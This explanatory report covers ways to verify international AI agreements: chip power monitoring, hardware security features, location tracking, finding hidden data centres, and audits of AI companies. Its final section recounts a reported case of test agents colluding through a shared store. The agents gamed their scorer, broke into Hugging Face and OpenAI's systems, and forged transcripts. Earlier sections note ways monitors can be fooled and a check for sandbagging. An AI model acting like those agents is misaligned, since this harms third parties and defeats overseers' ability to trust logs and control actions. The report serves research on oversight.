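A probe could also reveal too much, since researchers have used electrical and magnetic signals to recover the structure of models and even their weights. Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million measurements a second, but their results were almost as good when they kept only one in 256. A much coarser probe might therefore be enough for inspectors and easier for an operator to accept.

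### Three experiments in 2026

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) tested the built-in sensors on chips ranging from a laptop's graphics processor to Nvidia's B200. The researchers used the readings to build a classifier, a program that learns categories from labelled examples. It correctly classified 98.2 per cent of the recordings as machine-learning training or something else. When they left one type of chip out of the examples, the classifier was still right at least 99 per cent of the time on that type, perhaps because the examples included many of the same programs running on other chips.

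These results assume that nobody tampers with the readings. That is reasonable when a cloud company monitors its customers, since a customer does not control the machine's underlying software, but not when inspectors suspect the data centre's owner. Rahman and Tajdari say the chips would then need protected sensors, signed readings and monitoring software that the owner cannot replace.

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this problem in September by clamping a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. They recorded inference and three kinds of training on 17 models with 4 to 21 billion weights, along with 25 activities unrelated to AI, including idling. Their classifier told inference, training and non-AI activity apart with 97 per cent accuracy when tested on models that were not in its training data.

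In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used the same kind of chip and probe in November but gave his program no examples of training.

| Study | Measurement | Hardware | Sample | Examples the program learned from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari (June) | Nine built-in readings, once a second | Nine types of Nvidia chip | 1,404 runs, about 117 chip-hours | Training and other work | 98.2% correct; wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work |
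| Gargiulo and Kulp (September) | Current in the power cable | One H200 | 930 recordings of five seconds | Training and other work | 97% correct |
| Kimpson (November) | Current in the power cable | One H200 | 62 runs, 23.4 hours, one small model | Declared work only | Caught 188 of 188 hidden episodes; one false alarm in 8.8 hours |

### Looking for training, or for anything undeclared?

The June and September classifiers learned to recognize prohibited work. Kimpson's monitor learned to recognize only the declared work of reading users' prompts, generating answers and idling, and anything else should set off an alarm. It can therefore catch kinds of prohibited work that the classifiers were never trained on, but it will also flag harmless work that was not declared.

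Kimpson's monitor examined the current in five-second windows and started a new window every second. It raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked unfamiliar. On the test day, Kimpson hid training episodes of five seconds to four minutes among ordinary inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that he scored, with a median delay of three seconds.

The monitor raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was generating answers for just half an hour of that time and was idle for the rest. The monitor raised no false alarms during that half hour, which is too short a test to rule out a rate of six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every nine hours would overwhelm inspectors at a site with 100,000 chips.

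Deliberate disguise or a bad baseline recording can defeat some of these checks, although the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. A monitor that raises no alarm therefore does not prove that a chip is doing only what its operator declared. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the baseline recording and later run a known training job on the chip to check that the alarm goes off.

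The baseline also has to cover several days and every kind of declared work. When Kimpson recorded the baseline in a single session, the monitor wrongly flagged 29 per cent of ordinary answer generation on other days. With a baseline that contained only answer generation, it signalled an alarm 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle.

An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson's monitor reacted the same way to training, to calculations unrelated to AI, and to a training run that discarded all its changes to the weights. He compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors investigate but may have an innocent explanation.

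The better method therefore depends on the site. The operator of a data centre that runs one approved model all day can easily list what the chips will be doing. A classifier would suit a cloud company better, because a company with thousands of customers can't make such a list. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubted that power readings alone would be enough against a well-resourced state. They thought the method might work if inspectors had temporary access to the operator's code, which would give them reliable examples of its normal work.

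### How much computing could a power meter miss?

A rule may limit the amount of computing as well as the kind. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked how much hidden computing a power meter could rule out. This is hard to determine because a chip can use different amounts of energy for the same number of operations, depending, for example, on the number format and where the data is stored.

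Suppose an operator declares 100 units of work, and each unit can take anywhere from 8 to 10 joules. A reading of 1,000 joules could come from 100 declared units at 10 joules each, or from 100 declared units and 25 hidden ones at 8 joules each. If inspectors re-run the declared work and find that it takes at least 9.9 joules a unit, at most 10 joules are left over, enough for 1.25 hidden units at 8 joules each.

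The real uncertainty is much larger. Kimpson and colleagues calculated from measurements on Nvidia A100 chips that a power meter alone might fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. This upper limit is deliberately cautious, but they also found that an operator could hide at least 41 per cent. The upper limit fell to 5.9 per cent when they assumed that inspectors could re-run the declared work and impose the strictest conditions the study considered.

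If the same percentages applied to a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, 41 per cent would be enough to repeat the Grok 4 training run in about a year, while 5.9 per cent would take seven years or more. Power meters are therefore much more useful combined with re-runs than alone.

Measuring a building's total power use would be less intrusive than putting a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a program that searches those readings for the steady rhythm of a large training run. In simulations, it found training hidden among declared inference. A real data centre also runs many smaller jobs, some of which can look like training, so the method still needs a test on real power readings.

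### What could a chip prove about itself?

Sensors monitor a chip from outside. Engineers have also proposed features that would let the chip itself produce evidence, and some are already sold for commercial security.

Secure boot checks the chip's basic software each time the chip starts. The manufacturer signs approved software with a secret key, and permanent circuits in the chip block any software without a valid signature. This would prove that the chip started with approved software, for example that the operator had not replaced a monitoring program. It would not show what the chip computed afterwards.

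Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of the machine that even its owner should be unable to read. The chip can then sign a statement identifying the program it ran. Under the weapons-test rule described earlier, this could prove that a particular model had taken the agreed test and received a particular score, while keeping the questions and the weights secret. Nvidia's H100 supports this, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the feature did not yet work across many chips, as a frontier training run would require. Researchers have also repeatedly broken Intel's older system, SGX.

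Compute metering counts a chip's operations. The total across all the chips in a training run could prove that the run stayed below a limit such as 10²⁶ FLOP, but it would not reveal what the model learned. The H100 already has counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an operator could interfere with them through the chip's software. Nobody has published a working prototype of a secure meter.

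A "guarantee processor" would be a separate security chip that shares a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and checks all the data going in and out. It could prove how much computing the AI chip had done, which data it had used, and that the AI chip had not carried out certain operations. If someone broke into the enclosure, the processor would erase its secret keys and might permanently disable the AI chip. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Ansari points out that nobody has published an estimate of how much the processor would slow those chips down.

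Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from deployable now to speculative. Governments can already inspect buildings, meter a site's electricity and collect cloud companies' records. Secure metering, guarantee processors and confidential computing strong enough for regulators still need research. Chips that cannot start a training run until several governments approve it are speculative. So the features that treaties need most are the least mature. The ratings are one author's judgement of published work, so secret projects may be further along.

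Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common enough. If work started now, they would reach that point in 2032 at the earliest. The plan also depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips. Ansari thinks this concentration could erode between about 2032 and 2036, so governments may by then find it harder to insist on the features.

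### Can a chip show where it is?

Location checks are closer to use. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a private key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. Since no signal can travel faster than light, a reply within 5 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 750 kilometres away. If the server were in Singapore, the chip could not be in mainland China. A slow reply proves little, because the network may have been busy.

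Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could provide such checks for less than $1 million over several years. The weak point is the chip's key, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, Scher and Thiergart warn. Extracting the key may be too much trouble for most smugglers, but not for a state.

Members of Congress want location checks to enforce American export controls, so one country would be imposing the checks on others without an agreement. Eight of them introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop AI chips from being smuggled into China, as Reuters reported in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, also wanted rules to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters.

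The chip industry's American trade association objected in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster says Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes already run on H100 chips.

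The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would allow periodic inspections at the buyer's site instead of electronic tracking, according to a clause quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Rehman objects that a buyer who knew when the inspectors were coming could move the evidence beforehand. This version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to start requiring some form of check on exported chips.

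The bill now looks likely to become law. Reports that China had obtained Nvidia chips in breach of export controls angered members of both parties, according to Digital Journal's *US Congress eyes tightened chip controls after Nvidia scandal* (2026). Congressional negotiators included the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill text they released on 8 December, Techkoll reported in *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both chambers still had to vote on the defence bill.

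On 30 November, Nvidia began on its own initiative to require newer cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to show where their chips are, as Stanciuc reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026). The software covers more than 100,000 chips and uses signal delays and server readings, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

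### Why does neither side trust the other's chips?

American plans to track chips gave China a reason to distrust American chips. In July 2025, two months after the Chip Security Act was introduced, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American calls for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or remote off-switches, but Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the H20.

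The regulator does not appear to have published any findings, and the dispute over exports now concerns newer chips. The US government allows sales of the more powerful H200 to China case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Another part of the defence bill would ban sales of the next generation, Blackwell, for at least 18 months.

China's suspicion would be reasonable even if the H20 had no hidden flaws. Such flaws are hard to rule out, which is a premise of the network-tap design, and the seller's government could later order the manufacturer to change the chip's software. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist features that would let a foreign government switch the chips off.

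The United States would have the same problem with Chinese chips. In 2022 its communications regulator banned approvals of new equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE on national security grounds. American inspectors would be no more willing to accept a declaration of computing use that relied on a meter built into a Huawei AI chip.

Ansari regards a backdoor added during design or manufacture as a more serious threat than tampering after delivery. A well-equipped laboratory could open and alter a few chips, but doing this to thousands would be impractical, while a factory could put the same flaw into every chip it made. Ansari suggests aiming for chips on which tampering leaves evidence, since no chip can be completely secure against a state.

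An open design for the security processor would let experts from both countries look for flaws, but it would not prove that the factory had followed the design. Inspectors could cut open a random sample of chips to check.

Outside sensors avoid much of the problem because the inspecting party does not have to trust the chip it is measuring. Like the optical splitters in the network-tap design, a current probe is simple enough for the operator to examine before installation. Rivals could start with probes if the operator let inspectors into the building.

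## Could a country hide data centres or research from inspectors?

A government determined to cheat could probably hide a data centre with a few thousand AI chips, and might manage to hide one with tens of thousands. One as large as the biggest commercial sites would be much harder to hide, because inspectors could look for its chips, cooling equipment and electricity supply. Research is easier still to hide than a small data centre, because it needs far less equipment. Network taps and current probes do not help to find hidden sites, because inspectors can only install them in buildings they know about.

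### Counting chips from the factory

MIRI's *Summary* recommends tracking AI chips rather than data centres, because many data centres do not train AI and only a few suppliers can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make that memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

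*How to Catch a GPU* proposes that inspectors register each new chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging into a monitored data centre. If tracking broke down, governments could halt production at a handful of plants. No country can currently build a secret factory for leading AI chips, because the plant would be too large and complex. China's own chipmaking complicates the plan, since inspectors would need access to Chinese plants too, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

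Chips sold before registration begins are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* uses Epoch AI's data to count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. With more work, researchers could probably trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could therefore contain roughly a million chips at most.

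These figures are estimates, not counts of chips tracked by serial number. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that they come from company disclosures, analysts and press reports, and that they cover who owns the chips but not where the chips are or who uses them. The unit is probably the H100-equivalent rather than the physical chip, since ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives Epoch AI's world total as 20 million H100-equivalents.

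Chip smuggling gives some idea of how many chips a count can miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. That is about 3 per cent of the world's stock, and almost as much computing power as the largest known AI data centre had in mid-2026. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been detected. At the top of that range, smuggled chips alone would exceed the supposed limit of one million for a hidden cluster.

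Mismatched records have exposed some of the gaps. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, found 56 restricted chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes. These buyers had little reason to hide the chips, because selling them is legal in China, but a secret government project would be more careful. However, a government that had signed a treaty would have to help inspectors trace chips, which China does not have to do under American export controls.

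The sooner registration starts, the smaller this gap becomes relative to the total. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, chips made in the first year of registration would make up about 60 per cent of the world's capacity by the end of that year.

### What satellites and electricity records can find

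A large AI data centre is easy to tell from a warehouse in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three signs that its researchers look for: rows of cooling units with fans, backup generators and an electrical substation. The number and size of the fans give a rough estimate of how much power the chips use. The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, partly from satellite images.

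By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI had located data centres with an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity (plausible range 30 to 79 per cent). Its figure a year earlier was 15 per cent, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The researchers often start from news reports, company announcements and building permits, which a secret project would not supply. They also focus on large sites and may miss many below 100 megawatts.

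Smaller data centres are harder to recognise because their cooling looks more ordinary. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the lower limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on such small buildings. A 1-megawatt site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A 100-kilowatt site, with about 100 H100-equivalents, fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

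The 10-megawatt limit rests on a single open study. In 2025 Joshua Clymer tested a program that tries to recognise data centres. It found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the study doesn't show whether the program can find sites of that size. Intelligence agencies with better images may be able to find smaller sites.

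Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can tell AI data centres from other kinds. Infrared images may help show which buildings are in use, because running and cooling chips around the clock keeps a building's temperature unusually steady.

Electricity records could also help reveal a data centre, because it draws nearly the same power day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. Inspectors would need the power company's cooperation to see the records, and a government could avoid the grid by building its own generators. Power records are most useful for checking a building that already looks suspicious.

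### What if the government hides the site on purpose?

All these estimates assume that nobody has disguised the building. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that inspectors could not rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one of 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a state could put the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips on the seabed. A submarine cable could supply the 150 to 200 megawatts required, and in most coastal waters natural changes in surface temperature would mask the heat. Repairs would be the main obstacle. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Technicians cannot get inside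 current underwater capsules without raising them.

Building the site would also attract attention, because only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the power cables the site would need. Teague and colleagues think a cheating country would do better to put the data centre underground or inside an ordinary-looking industrial building, where deliveries and staff would seem normal.

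Inspectors can use seismic sensors to look for machinery underground, but they have to place the sensors near a site they already suspect, and the operator can dampen the vibrations. To find hidden rooms in declared data centres, Baker and colleagues suggest checking the building against its design, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

Detection methods that are weak individually can still deter cheating when combined. In the earlier worked example, deterrence required a 25 per cent chance of detection. Two independent methods that each had a 15 per cent chance of finding a hidden site would together have about a 28 per cent chance. In practice the methods may not be independent, because a government that keeps its project small makes it harder for every method to detect.

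### What happens when AI needs less computing?

Whether a hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents matters depends on the limit it could break. Four of the proposed agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU* would ban training runs above fixed computing limits, which range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The table shows how long hidden sites of different sizes would take to reach such limits if their chips ran at 40 per cent of full speed.

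| Hidden site (H100-equivalents) | What an undisguised site looks like | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A shipping container | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | A building cooled like a hospital | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | A small building with unusually large cooling equipment | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | A large data centre | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

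Inspectors could safely miss a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents for years under the loosest limit, but would have to find sites the size of a shipping container under the strictest.

Any limit will tend to become stricter as better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability. If the computing needed halved every year, a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to come down to about 10²⁴ within ten years. If it fell by two-thirds a year, the limit would have to come down that far in a little over six years.

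More efficient chips make data centres easier to hide, because more computing fits into a 10-megawatt building. Training methods that need less communication between chips also make hiding easier, because a developer can divide the work among several small sites. These changes weaken factory registration less, because inspectors track each chip individually, however few a violation requires. But the proposals mostly cover specialised AI chips, and if the limit on computing were low enough, someone could also break it with gaming computers.

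### Can inspectors check limits on research?

Some researchers therefore want a halt to cover research as well as computing, so that better methods do not steadily weaken the limit on chips. But research is much harder to find. Scher reports that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. That is about 10²¹ FLOP in total, which eight H100s in a single server could do in less than four days.

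A secret team would still want a big cluster eventually, to test which of its ideas work at scale. Scher suggests that inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored clusters and look for undeclared methods. A team could then make a discovery in secret but would have trouble using it at scale without a large secret data centre.

Companies that already work on advanced AI could accept closer checks. An AI program might read their code and report only suspected violations, so inspectors would never see the rest. Inspectors could also work permanently at these companies, as American regulators have done at every nuclear power plant since 1978. If a company's models improved when its computing power and methods should have stayed the same, inspectors would have a reason to investigate.

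Automation could make secret AI research harder to detect. A secret project currently needs rare experts, and Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI. If AI systems did the research, a government would need only chips and a copy of a capable model, and far fewer people could reveal the project.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways to find covert projects. This judgement is based on other fields, since nobody has tried either against a state's secret AI programme.

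A whistleblower scheme depends on insiders who can reach inspectors and have some protection afterwards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties their information leads to, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2016 case in which three people earned $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. But those informants had courts that would protect them. Someone who exposed a secret state project could face prison, and there might be no fine to share. Scher suggests offering asylum to informants and their families.

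Informants helped to expose Iran's nuclear work and the Soviet biological weapons programme, but the first defector from the Soviet programme left 14 years after the treaty banning it took effect. A secret AI project could also employ far fewer people who might inform on it.

Inspectors could also interview researchers rather than wait for one to come forward. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors question staff, and Wasil and colleagues recommend regular interviews because an employer might block other contact with inspectors. Scher proposes that the researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That would protect the researcher from foreign inspectors, but it would also make the researcher very unlikely to reveal a secret government project.

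Lie detectors would add little. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take lie detector tests, but scientists have not established that the tests work for screening. Suppose a test caught 80 per cent of liars and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of honest people. If 20 out of 20,000 researchers were hiding something, the test would flag 16 of those 20, along with about 2,000 innocent colleagues.

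Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit informants and follow payments without the other country's consent. Past arms control treaties prohibited interfering with some forms of monitoring, such as satellites. For AI, intercepted internet traffic would reveal little, because the chips in a training run communicate mainly inside the building. Payments for chips may be more revealing, though a government can disguise them through shell companies. American agencies discovered Russia's banned cruise missile, but they also believed Iraq still had weapons programmes it had given up. A suspicion based on intelligence therefore needs an inspection to confirm it, but no country has used its right to demand one under the chemical weapons treaty.

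### Is it acceptable to monitor researchers?

Some of Scher's 28 possible measures would intrude deeply on researchers' lives. Governments could put monitoring software on their work computers, make them work in secure rooms without phones, review their papers before publication and run sting operations to see who would join a secret project. Scher warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The danger is greater because Scher leaves open which research an agreement would ban, and a vague ban would give officials a pretext to investigate almost anyone in the field.

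Supporters can point to nuclear weapons research, where American law treats design information as secret from the moment someone produces it. That precedent is reasonable for staff at a few companies that train the largest models, but much less convincing for university researchers. A broad definition of who could contribute to AI, including all software engineers, would cover tens of millions of people.

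The most intrusive measures would also do little about the most dangerous violators, because a government with a secret project would exempt its own researchers from the monitoring. Honest researchers elsewhere would still be monitored. Protected channels for whistleblowers restrict freedom much less and are more likely to expose such a project. Searches are more intrusive than these channels, but Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve each warrant.

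An agreement does not have to restrict research. The weapons-test rule described earlier limits which models a developer may release but leaves people free to study what they like. It would still become harder to enforce as the computing power needed to build a dangerous model fell, because more people could build one without inspectors noticing.

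## What does an audit of an AI company examine, and how far can it be relied on?

Auditors can examine an AI company's models, computers, records and staff. A thorough audit is fairly good at exposing careless mistakes but much worse at exposing lies. The company lets auditors in, so they do not have to search for a hidden building, but it also chooses most of what they see. The audits that AI companies accept today depend heavily on the companies' honesty.

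### Why audit the whole company?

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, because an accurate test of one model can still give a false picture of the company that built it. An auditor who tests only the best-known model may never learn of a riskier one, since a developer usually has many models at once, including research versions, variants for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product.

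A sound audit result can go out of date within days, because a model may become riskier when the company connects it to new tools or loosens a filter. Combining parts that are each safe may also produce an unsafe system. Protecting the public product achieves little if a thief can copy the model's weights from a badly guarded research server, because the thief can then run the model without the company's filters. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have lost research secrets to theft.

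Auditors would examine the company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware and how it divides that hardware among projects, and how it makes decisions. Records of chip use might reveal an unannounced training run, or just poor bookkeeping. Interviews can show whether staff follow the written rules. The auditors would then compare their findings with the company's public claims, its own policies, the law and good industry practice. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, they should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

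### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of audits that runs from a few weeks of testing to permanent monitoring that should work even if the company is determined to cheat. They describe their cost figures as loose estimates.

| Level | Duration and cost | What auditors can see | What they take on trust | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, mostly through remote queries; a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | Any deliberate concealment |
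| 2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training logs, records of chip use, past incidents, staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and nobody is deceiving them | Secret training runs, skilled fraud |
| 3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, including its weights, and any decision or process | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Sabotaged monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties |
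| 4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and sites visited at short notice | Very little | Entirely new ways to cheat, unknown flaws in well-studied encryption |

At level 1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of remote testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That is useful, but it reveals little about the company's other systems. At level 3, the auditor could say that no undisclosed training run had exceeded an agreed size, which is much closer to what a rival wants to know.

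In January 2026, level 1 was the best anyone had achieved in practice. METR's evaluation of GPT-5, summarised in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), shows how such work depends on the company's word. METR used AI to read the model's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. It also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. The checklist was a sensible precaution against misunderstandings, but a dishonest company could have given false answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information and little time.

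At level 2, auditors gather most of the evidence themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests, read the records of release decisions and ask staff how those decisions were actually made. This would expose a company that had done sloppy work or published only its favourable results. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the leading ones.

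Rival states would probably need level 4, in which several independently selected teams would make unannounced visits, take sample chips apart to look for tampering and offer rewards to employees who report missing computing power. The United States and China could each choose a team. Brundage and colleagues judged level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible when they wrote. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year if heavy investment began soon. The date for level 4 looks optimistic, because nobody has yet built the recording gateway or the sealed room described earlier, and Ansari estimates that new chip security features could not be common before 2032.

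Money is a smaller obstacle. Even several million dollars a year is little for a company that uses a $35 billion data centre.

### Testing a model without taking it away

Developers will not give auditors a copy of a model's weights, so the auditor has to test the model while the company keeps it, usually by remote access. The auditor sends questions over the internet and reads the answers ("black-box" access), and may also see some of the model's internal workings ("grey-box") or all of them, including the weights ("white-box"). The company can switch off its safety filters for the test so that the auditor can see what the model could do if they failed.

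Remote access does not prove that the model under test is the one customers use. To check this, Level 2 auditors would compare statistical patterns in the two models' answers. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to promise not to keep the test material or train on it, to stop them from training models to pass the test. They suggest that auditors plant distinctive data in the material. If a later model could reproduce the planted data, the company would have broken its promise.

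Auditors working under supervision at the company's offices can read records that the company would never send out. Companies planning a merger do something similar with "clean teams", whose members see the other side's secrets but stay out of decisions in which those secrets would create a conflict of interest. On-site auditors can also question staff and ask for more documents. But they can't easily tell whether the documents they receive are complete, and the company may be able to see what they look for.

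Confidential computing, the protected chip feature described earlier, gives both sides more secrecy. The demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenMined ran on H100 chips, but Brundage and colleagues note that it covered only small systems outside commercial use. Even at full scale, the method would not prove that customers get the same model that was tested. None of these kinds of access would reveal a model that the company had not mentioned.

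### METR's investigation of OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. (An agent is a model that works through a long task by giving commands to a computer.) OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, study what had happened, and they published their findings on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) also sets out the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

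The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI chose the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation was also excluded. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, except a general description of the scope and terms.

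The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down.

They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had turned a shared software store into a message board. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, so they looked for ways to fool the program that would score them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

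When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, roughly 95 per cent of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. An audit limited to OpenAI's public products would have missed that model. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the hacking at the time, so even an honest assurance from the company could have been wrong.

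METR also checked whether its evidence was complete. Agents had written every message on the board, so the investigators picked messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. By the second visit they had about 285 transcripts, but they could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

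OpenAI had earlier preferred to publish and describe the gaps, because collecting everything would take much longer. After this result, it invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, Wijk and colleagues found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. They estimate that the final set of transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board.

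Comparing two sets of records in this way is a good test for gaps, and other auditors could copy it. It is weaker against fraud, because both sets came from OpenAI. The agents had also falsified some transcripts, a problem few auditors in other industries face. They had learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained such false entries. All the entries found were small experiments, but the investigators could not rule out better forgeries.

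There was also more material than people could have read in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind the other 5 per cent or so of the attacking agents. The model made mistakes that the investigators sometimes did not notice for a while, and they say they might not have caught it lying.

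OpenAI's control over publication also had some effect on the public report. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They stand by those conclusions, but admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some decisions about wording and redactions.

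A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected to OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get, with full editorial independence, and a law to compel it if companies refuse. The criticism is fair, since OpenAI set the dates and made the final decision on redactions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself had already called for companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the most serious, or at least review the company's own investigation.

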